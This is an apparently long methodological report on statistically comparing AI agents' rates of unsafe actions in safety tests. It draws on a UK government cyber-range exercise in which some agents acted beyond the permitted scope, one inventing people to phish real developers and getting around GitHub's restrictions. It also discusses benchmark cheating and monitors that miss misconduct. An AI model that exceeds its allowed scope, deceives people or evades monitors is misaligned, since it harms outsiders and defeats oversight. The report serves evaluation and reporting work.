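After adjustment, B is 7.5 points worse than A. To find the standard error, the evaluator calculates r(1 − r)/n for each of the four cells, where r is the rate and n the number of runs, multiplies it by the square of the cell's share, adds the results and takes the square root. The standard error is 6.3 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 20 points. The adjustment removes the reason to think A is worse, but the interval includes zero, so the evaluator can't conclude that B is worse.

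Two thirds of that variance comes from one cell, B's 20 runs with the internet on. Another 60 runs there would cut the margin from 12 points to 9. Adjustment can correct for an unbalanced test, but the result is less precise than a balanced test would give. Dividing the original 200 runs equally among the four cells would have given a margin of 10 points.

### Who chooses the mix

An equal mix of tasks is still a choice, and the overall rate can depend heavily on which mix is chosen. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. Its overall success rate is 35% if three quarters of the work is the first task, and 65% if three quarters is the second. The paper also points out that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

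Adding a model C to the example shows how the choice can favour a model. C has the same results as B with the internet on (6 unsafe runs out of 20), but only 2 unsafe runs out of 80 with it off.

| Share of runs with internet on | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5% | 12% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 8% | 14% | 8% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 20% | 16.3% |
| 90% | 18.5% | 28% | 27.3% |

B is worse than A under every mix because it is worse in both conditions. The order of A and C depends on the mix and changes at 20% internet use. Without falsifying anything, the company that makes C could choose a mix with 10% internet use and defend it by saying that most of its customers work offline, and A's maker could choose 50% and call it neutral.

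The mix of conditions should depend on the purpose of the comparison. A buyer should use the mix found in its own work, so a firm whose agents are nearly always online should use something close to the last row. A worst-case comparison needs no mix, since it depends only on the most dangerous condition. A comparison of the models' own tendencies has no natural mix, which is a good reason to report the separate rates first and treat any average as a convenient summary.

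Equal weights are a common default. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on agents that operate ordinary software, recommends averaging results within each app before averaging across apps, so that an app with many test scenarios doesn't dominate the total. But if customers spend 90% of their time in one app, the result will poorly predict what happens to them.

The mix also affects precision. B's standardised rate has a margin of error of 6 points when internet runs make up 10% of the mix and 18 points when they make up 90%, because the rate then depends almost entirely on B's 20 internet runs.

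### The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio

Medical researchers often summarise such a table with a method named after the statisticians Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel. It compares odds, the number of unsafe runs divided by the number of safe ones. If n is the number of runs by both models in a condition, the adjusted odds ratio is

sum over conditions of (A unsafe × B safe / n) ÷ sum over conditions of (A safe × B unsafe / n)

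With the internet on, the two terms are 16 × 14 / 100 = 2.24 and 64 × 6 / 100 = 3.84. With it off, they are 1 × 72 / 100 = 0.72 and 19 × 8 / 100 = 1.52. The ratio is therefore 2.96 / 5.36, or 0.55, so A's odds of an unsafe run are a little over half of B's under the same conditions. The crude ratio from the totals is 1.26, which would make A's odds higher than B's. The 95% interval for the adjusted ratio is about 0.2 to 1.5, which includes 1 (no difference), so this method also leaves it uncertain which model has the higher odds.

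This method doesn't require anyone to choose a mix of conditions, but its formula still weights them based on the number of runs in each cell. That is harmless when the odds ratio is similar in every condition, as it is for A and B (0.58 with the internet on and 0.47 with it off). For A and C, the odds ratios are 0.58 with the internet on and 2.05 with it off, and the method combines them into 0.72. A reader who saw only the combined figure would conclude that A is the safer model and would not learn that it had the higher rate of unsafe actions with the internet off.

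The result is also sensitive to single runs because the counts are small. If A's one unsafe offline run had been safe, its odds ratio against B would have been 0.41 instead of 0.55.

### Regression and interactions

A table with two conditions is easy to adjust by hand. With four kinds of network, three filter modes and several scaffolds, many cells would have only a few runs, and evaluators usually turn to regression. For an unsafe run with probability p, a logistic regression for the example would be

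log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (model is A) + c × (internet on) + d × (model is A and internet on)

The term b is the difference between the models with the internet off, and c is the effect of internet access on model B. The interaction term d allows internet access to affect A and B differently. Without d, the regression gives an adjusted odds ratio of 0.56, almost the same as the Mantel–Haenszel estimate.

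Leaving out the interaction requires a strong assumption that small tests can rarely check. In the example, the estimated effect of internet access on A's odds is 1.2 times its effect on B's, but the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 14, which is compatible with nearly any pattern. A "not significant" result is therefore a poor reason to drop the interaction, because it provides almost no evidence about whether the interaction exists.

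*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) used a regression with one term per model and one per scaffold, adjusting for differences in difficulty between benchmarks. The model terms covered a range of 0.451 in score and the scaffold terms only 0.087, so the paper concludes that the choice of model dominates. But without an interaction term, the regression estimates only each scaffold's average effect on scores, and would miss a scaffold that helped one model and hurt another.

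*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that kind of pattern on τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools. Changing only the scaffold shifted a model's score by up to 0.267 and changed how the models ranked. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet in one scaffold and finished last in another. The study ran only 15 tasks per combination, with one attempt at each, so its exact figures are unreliable. Both studies measured success rather than misconduct, but the large effect of one scaffold on GLM-5.3's rate of harmful acts, described earlier, suggests that evaluators should expect a scaffold's effect on misconduct to differ between models too.

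Regression also has trouble when a cell contains no unsafe runs. If A had no unsafe runs offline, the best-fitting value of b in the full equation would be minus infinity, which software may report as a huge negative number with an even larger standard error. One solution is to add information from outside the cell.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model assumes that scenarios are somewhat similar, and uses data from all of them to estimate the rate of unsafe runs in each one. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Suppose an AI model is unsafe in 10% of runs on average, and the analysis gives this average the weight of ten runs. A scenario with one unsafe run out of two then gets an estimated rate of (1 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 17%, instead of 50%. A scenario with 50 unsafe runs out of 100 gets 46%, because it has much more data. In a real analysis, the data largely determine how much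 weight the average gets.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), AISI's framework for this kind of analysis, combines hierarchical models with Bayesian estimation and can include terms for test conditions such as the scaffold or the amount of reasoning. In one real example with an unbalanced mix of questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The pooled average is 78% because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the coding and reasoning scores. Luettgau and colleagues describe this as what one would intuitively expect, but it amounts to giving coding and reasoning equal weight, and a software company might prefer another mix.

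The agent example used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 practical tasks, with about ten attempts per task. Agents tended to pass every attempt at a task or fail every one. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate fitted these results better than one that didn't. Unsafe actions may well follow the same pattern.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a follow-up that uses the same software, compared hierarchical models with simpler methods. The hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of agent data than those from a cluster bootstrap. This helps with expensive tests that have few runs. But a stable estimate can still be inaccurate, since an analysis that always pulled estimates strongly towards the average would also be stable.

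Sharing information across scenarios is usually reasonable, but sharing it across models can make a dangerous model with few runs look typical, because its estimate is pulled towards the lower rates of safer models. The evaluator should show the raw rate beside the estimate so that readers can see how far the estimate moved.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau et al.) treats two models as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies inside the wider one, but this rule is unreliable for small counts. It would treat GPT-5.6 Sol in July (0.5% to 15%) as equivalent to a model with nine runs without an unsafe action (0% to 30%), although nine runs are too few to support that conclusion. Evaluators should instead claim equivalence only if the whole interval for the difference between the models lies within a margin they chose beforehand.

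Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all the possible questions that could have been in it. They tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that hierarchical models (in their terms, generalised linear mixed models) can estimate accuracy on all possible questions correctly and more precisely than simple averages. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two language models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the broader one. It adds that the method relies on extra assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

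NIST also found that, for a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models. If one model was tested on more "hard" tasks than another and the difficulty labels are poor, including them in a regression will leave much of the imbalance in place. Comparing models on the same individual tasks is safer because it doesn't require difficulty labels.

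### When the data can't separate model from condition

All these methods need some runs by each model under the same conditions. Suppose an evaluator tested model D only with classifiers off and model E only with them on. Any difference between their results could come from the model, the classifiers or both, and no formula can separate their effects. Standardisation can't be used because two of the four combinations of model and classifier setting have no runs. Mantel–Haenszel can't be used either, because the models were never tested under the same condition.

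Regression makes this problem easier to miss because the software may still produce an estimate. Some programs drop one of the two terms and attribute the whole difference to the other. In a Bayesian model, the estimate comes from the prior instead. This happened harmlessly in the GAIA example. Luettgau and colleagues tested o1 and o3-mini at several levels of reasoning effort, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview only without reasoning. The estimated effect of reasoning for those two models was close to zero, which was also where the prior was centred. Luettgau and colleagues note that these models had no runs with reasoning, but a reader who missed the note could conclude that reasoning wouldn't help them.

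In real data, models have often been tested on some of the same problems but not all. The Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with results for 72 models and 1,055 problems. Only 88.8% of the model-problem pairs have results, because older models were tested on an earlier set of 713 or 880 problems. The missing results are therefore concentrated among older models on newer problems, and comparing raw averages would mix the effect of a model's age with the difficulty of the newer problems. If each earlier set is contained in the later ones, every model can be compared on the 713 problems they share, but this leaves out the results on the rest.

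A model tested under both conditions can link the two sets of results. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that if a scaffold appears on only one benchmark, evaluators can't distinguish its effect from an effect of that particular scaffold-benchmark pairing. The study could estimate the two effects separately because one scaffold ran on eight benchmarks and another connected a ninth to those eight.

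A model tested under both sets of conditions can be used to adjust another model's score, but the adjustment is accurate only if the change in conditions affects both models equally. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a software benchmark in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. If a rival had a score only in Claude Code, a reader might subtract 9.5 points to estimate its score in the standard scaffold, but this assumes that Claude Code helps both models equally. The paper also cites scaffold effects on a related benchmark of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, so the error in such an estimate could easily exceed the difference between two leading models.

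The best remedy is to test each model under the conditions it missed. The evaluator should also repeat some of the earlier tests, since the model, the scaffold or the websites may have changed since then. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can publish the rates side by side without ranking the models. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) does something similar for language models that grade other models. It reports accuracy separately for eight conditions, such as sensitivity to length or to the order of the answers, and includes a matrix of which benchmarks can support which condition, so readers can see gaps that an average would hide.

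### Bounds under stated assumptions

When the data don't support a ranking, the evaluator can still calculate the range of rates possible under an explicit assumption. Suppose model D had 12 unsafe runs out of 60 (20%) with the filter off, and model E had 9 out of 60 (15%) with the filter on. E's rate with the filter off is unknown.

| Assumption about E's filter | E's rate with the filter off | Compared with D's 20% |
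|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% | Either could be worse |
| It never provokes an unsafe run | At least 15% | Either could be worse |
| It also prevents no more than half of unsafe runs | 15% to 30% | Either could be worse |
| It prevents between 40% and half of unsafe runs | 25% to 30% | E is worse |

The last row comes from dividing 15% by the share of unsafe runs that get past the filter, which is between 0.5 and 0.6. The break-even point may be the most useful figure. The models are equal if the filter prevents a quarter of E's unsafe runs, because 15% is three quarters of 20%. Anyone with evidence about the filter, such as tests of a similar product with the filter on and off, can then judge whether it probably prevents more or less than a quarter.

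These ranges don't allow for chance. The 95% interval for 9 of 60 is about 8% to 26%, which widens the last row's range to 14% to 52%. So even under the strongest assumption in the table, the results don't show that E is worse.

Bounds can also show that an imbalance is too small to explain a difference. For example, the division of July's runs between AISI's two cyber ranges is unknown. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol behaved identically on each range, and one range was riskier, the ratio of their overall rates could be no larger than the ratio of their shares of runs on the riskier range. The observed rates differ by a factor of 7.3. For the ranges alone to explain that gap, GPT-5.6 Sol could have had at most 14% of its runs on the riskier range, or four of 35, even if Mythos 5 had all of its runs there.

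The same calculation applies to the faulty prompts. XenoSpectrum reports that ten of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 23%, had faulty prompts. For these prompts alone to explain a factor of 7.3, GPT-5.6 Sol could have had at most one such run, and unsafe runs would have to be almost nonexistent with correct prompts. AISI found some unsafe runs with correct prompts, so the faulty prompts are unlikely to be the full explanation, though two imbalances could together explain more than either does alone. The factor of 7.3 is also very imprecise, and if the true gap is smaller, a smaller imbalance could explain it.

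### Can evaluators choose the result they want?

Adjustment gives an evaluator many opportunities to choose a convenient result. If each of five conditions can be included in a regression or left out, there are 32 possible analyses, even before choosing a mix of conditions, interactions or a prior. An evaluator who tries them all and publishes the most convenient one can make the result look rigorous. Some readers may reasonably prefer raw totals, which leave less room for this.

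But a raw total also depends on the mix of conditions each model happened to get. In the example, A's total reflects 80% internet use and B's reflects 20%. No one planning a fair comparison would choose to weight the conditions differently for each model.

Writing the analysis plan down before the first run is also the best protection against choosing a method for its convenient result. The evaluator should record the main mix of conditions, the conditions to adjust for, any interactions, the prior, and what to do about empty cells. A public, dated copy lets others check that the plan did not change. Luettgau and colleagues similarly argue that priors in Bayesian analyses involve judgment, but that other researchers can criticise a choice that is stated openly. If the data already exist, an analyst can write and test the code on a copy with the model names shuffled, and restore the names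 only when the method is final.

Publishing the count for every cell also lets readers check the results. In the example, eight numbers are enough to reproduce every result for A and B and to try another mix of conditions. The evaluator can save readers some of that work by showing the ranking under several mixes and giving the point where it changes. "B is worse than A in both conditions" and "C is worse than A if more than 20% of runs have internet access" are more informative than a single adjusted rate, and an evaluator who reports results this way has little to gain from choosing a favourable mix.

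An evaluator can't plan adjustments for problems nobody foresaw, such as July's faulty prompts. When such a problem appears, the evaluator should report the planned analysis first, then the new one, and note that they decided to add it after the results were known.

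## What to disclose with the count

A reader can check an adjusted rate, or replace it with a better one, only if the evaluator publishes the test conditions along with the counts. The table lists 14 items to publish, why each one matters, and how much of it AISI's public post on the July exercise gives. "Missing" means the post does not give the figure. Two entries rely on other sources. Järviniemi and colleagues published the agents' instructions, and XenoSpectrum reported the ten faulty prompts.

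| Item | Why a reader needs it | July exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An update can change behaviour without changing the name | Two models named, without exact versions. Missing: names of the other five |
| Purpose | It determines which conditions are fair | To compare two cyber ranges, with settings meant to show maximum capability |
| Runs per model and condition | A count means little without them | 43, 35, and 44 for five models together. Missing: the split of the 44, and runs per range |
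| Internet access, stated and actual | Agents may act on a false description | Actual: open. Stated: no rules for using it |
| Classifier mode | A blocking filter hides what the model would have done | Developers' cyber classifiers off. Missing: which other filters stayed on |
| Scaffold and budgets | Long runs and insistent instructions can raise the count | Tools and instructions published later. Missing: limits on turns and time |
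| Scope wording | It shows which limits the agents had to infer | Networks to attack and systems to leave alone, but nothing on manipulating people |
| Task faults | An unsolvable task puts pressure on the agent to break the rules | "A number of runs" had faulty prompts, including ten by Mythos 5. Missing: figures for other models |
| Rule for unsafe actions | Different rules count different things | Distinct actions beyond the scope of the test. Missing: how reviewers grouped linked steps |
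| Monitor error | A model whose misconduct is hard to spot looks safer | Automated scans and expert reading of all 122 runs. Missing: misses and false alarms for each model |
| Excluded and shortened runs | Dropping or cutting runs can favour one model | All 122 runs included. Missing: how many ended early, by model |
| Raw cells | Readers can apply their own weights | Actions and affected runs by model. Missing: the same counts by range and prompt, and which runs drew on earlier ones |
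| Uncertainty | Small counts vary by chance | "A small number of events". Missing: intervals |
| Who set the conditions | They may have a stake in the result | The evaluator, with the developers' permission to disable classifiers |

AISI could fill most of the gaps in little space. For each of the 14 combinations of seven models and two ranges, it could print the number of runs, how many had a faulty prompt, how many it cut short and how many were unsafe. Publishing these 56 numbers would let readers check whether the ranges or the faulty prompts could explain part of Mythos 5's excess, without revealing how the attacks worked.

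The entry on monitor error should also state whether reviewers saw the model's full reasoning or a summary. Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, this smaller model at one point appeared to refuse to continue, writing that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering, and then resumed. A summary can omit the sentence that reveals a plan, which favours a model whose reasoning is summarised over one whose full reasoning reviewers can read.

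### What existing rules require

The most detailed reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), is voluntary. It sets out 28 criteria for the reports that AI companies publish with new models. Anyone can use them to score a report, giving one point for each criterion met and half a point for each partly met. Version 1 covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, but McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. The score measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a badly designed evaluation can get full marks if the company describes it well.

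STREAM counts information only if it appears in the model report itself. This is a good rule for incident reports too. A reader needs AISI's post, technical report, and later study, plus separate accounts by Anthropic and OpenAI, to assemble the facts of the July exercise.

STREAM also requires companies to report results under alternative conditions, such as different levels of safeguards, or to state that they ran no such tests. It cites an OpenAI model report in which the version with safety mitigations scored higher on two tests than the version without them. Readers therefore can't assume that a safeguard will move a score in a particular direction.

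The EU's AI Act is binding, but companies choose whether to sign the European Commission's detailed guidance, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which has a chapter on safety and security for developers of the most capable models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can also show by other means that they comply with the Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, but the Code itself says that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

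None of this applies to AISI, which develops no models for sale. But companies that sign the Code must give the EU's AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding a model's systemic risks (large-scale risks such as cyberattacks or loss of control). They must also explain how they ran and scored each test and supply at least five random samples of its inputs and outputs.

Five samples will often miss rare misconduct. Five random runs by GPT-5.6 Sol from the July exercise would have had a 14% chance of including its one unsafe run. Five by Mythos 5 would have had a 71% chance of including at least one of its nine unsafe runs. Companies also have to supply any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk. This is a better safeguard against missing rare events, but the company decides which transcripts qualify. The AI Office can ask for more random samples.

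The table compares STREAM and the Code with the 14 items. "Not named" means companies have no specific duty to report the item, though the Code mentions some of these items, such as sample size, as examples of rigorous testing.

| Item | STREAM | EU Code (reports to the AI Office) |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Required | Required |
| Purpose | Required | Required, as the risk under study |
| Runs per model and condition | Runs per model | Not named |
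| Internet access | Tools such as web search, but no check of actual access | Not named |
| Classifier mode | Required | Comparison of risks with and without safeguards |
| Scaffold and budgets | Required | Part of a general account of how the company drew out the model's abilities |
| Scope wording | Example prompts, if possible | Only through sample transcripts |
| Task faults | Quality checks on answer keys | Not named |
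| Rule for unsafe actions | Scoring method | Scoring method |
| Monitor error | Agreement with other graders, but not for each model | Not named |
| Excluded and shortened runs | Excluded questions, but not runs | Not named |
| Raw cells | Summary statistics only | All relevant results, in no set format |
| Uncertainty | Required | Not named |
| Who set the conditions | The developer's part in creating the test | Access and resources of internal and outside testers |

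Neither requires a check of what the agent could actually reach, or a count of faulty tasks and shortened runs for each model. These items matter little for a list of chemistry questions, which has no network settings and can't run for 30 hours, but they can determine the result of a comparison between agents.

US guidance is also voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, with practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft covers agents as well as language models. NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover agent tests. It refers readers to the NIST draft and other documents for advice on scaffolds and on configuring the isolated test environment.

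However, the NIST draft addresses only automated benchmarks. The July count began with a security alarm in an exercise designed for another purpose. An evaluator in that position needs rules for defining events after the fact, merging linked steps and handling runs cut short by an emergency, and these issues fall outside benchmarking. NIST is extending its guidance to other kinds of test. In November it published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on a draft about uplift, which is the improvement in people's performance at a task when they have access to an AI system.

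### How wording changes the comparison

AISI writes that it disabled the developers' cyber classifiers for the whole evaluation, but this comes further down its post than the counts. Near the top, it attributes 17 actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "with cyber classifiers (mechanisms to prevent misuse) disabled". The position of that phrase suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol had its classifiers off while Mythos 5 had them on.

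AISI does not explain the difference. Anthropic already supplies Mythos 5 to its partners without cyber safeguards, so perhaps there was nothing to disable. If that is the reason, AISI should say so, because it affects how close each model was to its normal form. If the classifiers were off for both, starting the sentence with "With cyber classifiers disabled for all models" would make that clear.

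News reports differed in how much of this context they kept. The Record and Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* both reported that the actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs and that AISI had turned the classifiers off for the test in general. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* gave the counts of 17 and 2 without the number of runs, but it mentioned the classifiers and said the actions belonged to "a few connected behaviors".

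Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* opens by saying that the two models launched attacks 19 times, with Mythos 5 involved in 17 of them. This counts each of 19 linked actions as an attack. The number of runs appears only in a quoted AISI passage that also contains the ambiguous phrase about classifiers.

None of the four reports gave the number of runs for Mythos 5 (43) or GPT-5.6 Sol (35). A reader of The Record could work out that 8% of all runs were unsafe, but not the rate for either model.

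"17 of 19" is a poor substitute for how often each model misbehaved because it only shows how the unsafe actions were divided between the models. A reader could easily mistake Mythos 5's 89% share for its chance of misbehaving, when only 21% of its runs were unsafe. The share also depends on how much AISI tested the other model. If AISI had run GPT-5.6 Sol 350 times instead of 35 and seen the same rate, it would have counted 20 unsafe actions from that model, and Mythos 5's share would have fallen to 46% without any change in its behaviour.

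A fair headline sentence for the same data would be:

"In UK hacking tests with open internet access and cyber classifiers off, Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35."

The sentence gives both denominators and the two most important conditions. It leaves out the most serious attack, which deserves its own sentence, since a rate can't convey that an agent invented people to deceive a stranger. The table to go with it would be:

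| Model | Runs | Unsafe runs | Share of runs (95% Wilson interval) | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% (11% to 35%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.5% to 15%) | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% (0% to 8%, for their average) | 0 |

A short note should state that some agents used material left by earlier ones, which makes the intervals too narrow, and that at least ten of Mythos 5's runs had faulty prompts. It should also warn against ranking the five other models, since some may have had only a few runs.

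### Applying the table to a public tracker and a system card

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which ranks models by how often they cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were at the other end of the ranking, at 50.9% and 62.8%.

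The number of runs matters less here than the number of scenarios. If every model completed the same number of runs in each of the 25 scenarios, there must have been at least 29 runs per scenario, or 725 per model, because no smaller number can produce both 0.8% and 4.1% after rounding. Even with that many runs, a single scenario could account for almost all of Fable 5.2's rate, because a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4.0%. Counts for each scenario would show whether that happened.

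If the intraclass correlation is 0.5, the value assumed earlier for AISI's simulated scenarios, 725 runs at 29 per scenario are equivalent to about 48 independent runs. The difference between Astra and Fable 5.2 would then be 3 points, give or take 6, and the difference between the two worst models would be 12 points, give or take 20. The ranking would clearly separate the two worst of these five models from the other three but wouldn't establish an order within either group.

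Readers also need to know what counted as cheating, since looking up an answer is much less serious than attacking a stranger's server. For Fable 5.2, they need to know whether the classifiers were on. If Fable 5.2 sends restricted requests to another model, as Fable 5 does, some of its runs may include that model's actions.

Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises evaluations to AI developers, including scores that compare their models with those of competitors. Because of this business, the tracker should state who set the test conditions, which ranked companies are customers, and whether any of those customers saw the scenarios beforehand. Selling tests to the companies it ranks doesn't make Gray Swan's results wrong, and developers would have little use for private results that flattered them.

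OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card gives a very different kind of figure, a forecast of about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. Several items in the table are easy to fill in from the card, including the purpose (to predict behaviour in use) and who set the conditions (OpenAI).

People who quote the forecast are most likely to leave out its unit. The forecast of 8.6 per 100,000 counts abusive replies in chats, while July's figure of 3% from AISI's test counts hacking runs that lasted for hours. Comparing the two without their units would make GPT-5.6 Sol look more than 300 times safer in the forecast than in AISI's test. The number of replayed conversations matters too. At the forecast rate, OpenAI would need about 116,000 replies to expect ten violations, and a test with 10,000 replies would probably find one or none.

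### What evaluators have reason to withhold

Readers could answer most questions about a count from full transcripts, but publishing them can do harm. The July transcripts contain malicious code and show how an agent got around GitHub's restrictions. Evaluators can remove such details and still publish every number in the reporting table. STREAM allows a company to black out the dangerous parts of an example task as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. In one model answer, McCaslin and colleagues give the number and approximate length of the steps they withhold.

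Published tasks can also spoil later tests, because agents can look up the solutions. According to NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*, CAISI uses a version of CVE-Bench that mixes public and private tasks. An evaluator can publish a few tasks, say whether they are typical, and keep the rest private until it retires the test. But outsiders can't check private tasks for faults like the ones in July's prompts.

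Developers have legitimate secrets, such as how a classifier works or what an unreleased model can do. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the full report, with redactions only where national security laws require them. The public gets a summary, from which companies may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. This protects secrets but gives little evidence to the buyers and researchers who compare models. Confidentiality rarely justifies withholding the number of runs. Even if AISI had promised not to name the other five models, it could have called them C to G and given the number of runs for each.

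A publisher should also protect the people an agent targeted. AISI told GitHub before publishing, worked with the company to notify the users involved, and contacted other affected parties. The Record reports that AISI did not identify the open-source project. Naming it would have exposed a volunteer to attention without improving the count. AISI and GitHub also removed what the agents had left behind, which protects the public and keeps later agents from finding it. Because this removal also takes away public evidence, evaluators should keep a complete private copy for reviewers. Companies that sign the EU Code must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years.

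### Outside review and the developer's reply

When an evaluator can't publish its transcripts, it can show them to an independent reviewer who reports on whether the count is sound. STREAM likewise lets a company leave sensitive details out of its report if it shares them with an independent party and includes that party's statement. AISI plans to have METR review the July exercise, although the two had not settled the review's scope when AISI published.

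Preparing for such a review can itself improve a count. Anthropic noticed the gap in its first search for break-ins only while collecting transcripts for METR. If Anthropic had not noticed it, METR, whose access was restricted, could have read every transcript it received without knowing that others existed. A reviewer therefore needs a list of all runs, with their dates, models and lengths, and the right to choose which transcripts to read. The reviewer should state how many transcripts they read, how they chose them, and how often they disagreed with the original labels.

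The reviewer should also be independent of every company in the comparison. The EU Code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company whose model is under review.

Evaluators should show developers the findings about their own models before publication, since developers may know things the evaluators don't, such as whether a classifier was actually off. OpenAI's account of the July case is the clearest description of what GPT-5.6 Sol did. Anthropic's statement to Axios called for a "broader conversation" about testing agents safely but didn't help readers interpret the count. Evaluators should publish both kinds of reply, with dates, because companies sometimes revise them, as Anthropic did with its early claims about Claude's beliefs.

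A developer that is invited to reply to the findings should not be able to block their publication. When a company that has signed the EU Code gives outside evaluators access to a released model, it can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk. That is six weeks, which is long enough to check facts and fix a security hole. An evaluator who compares several models should give every developer the same deadline and the same kinds of material.

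Developers' replies can also bias the count. Developers have an incentive to contest flagged actions but not to point out ones that reviewers missed, so corrections will mostly lower the count, especially for the company with the most staff to argue its case. The evaluator can counter this by keeping the original counting rule, sending disputed actions to a reviewer who doesn't know which model took them, and rereading a random sample of each model's unflagged runs at the same time. The report should then give the count before and after corrections, with the reason for each correction.
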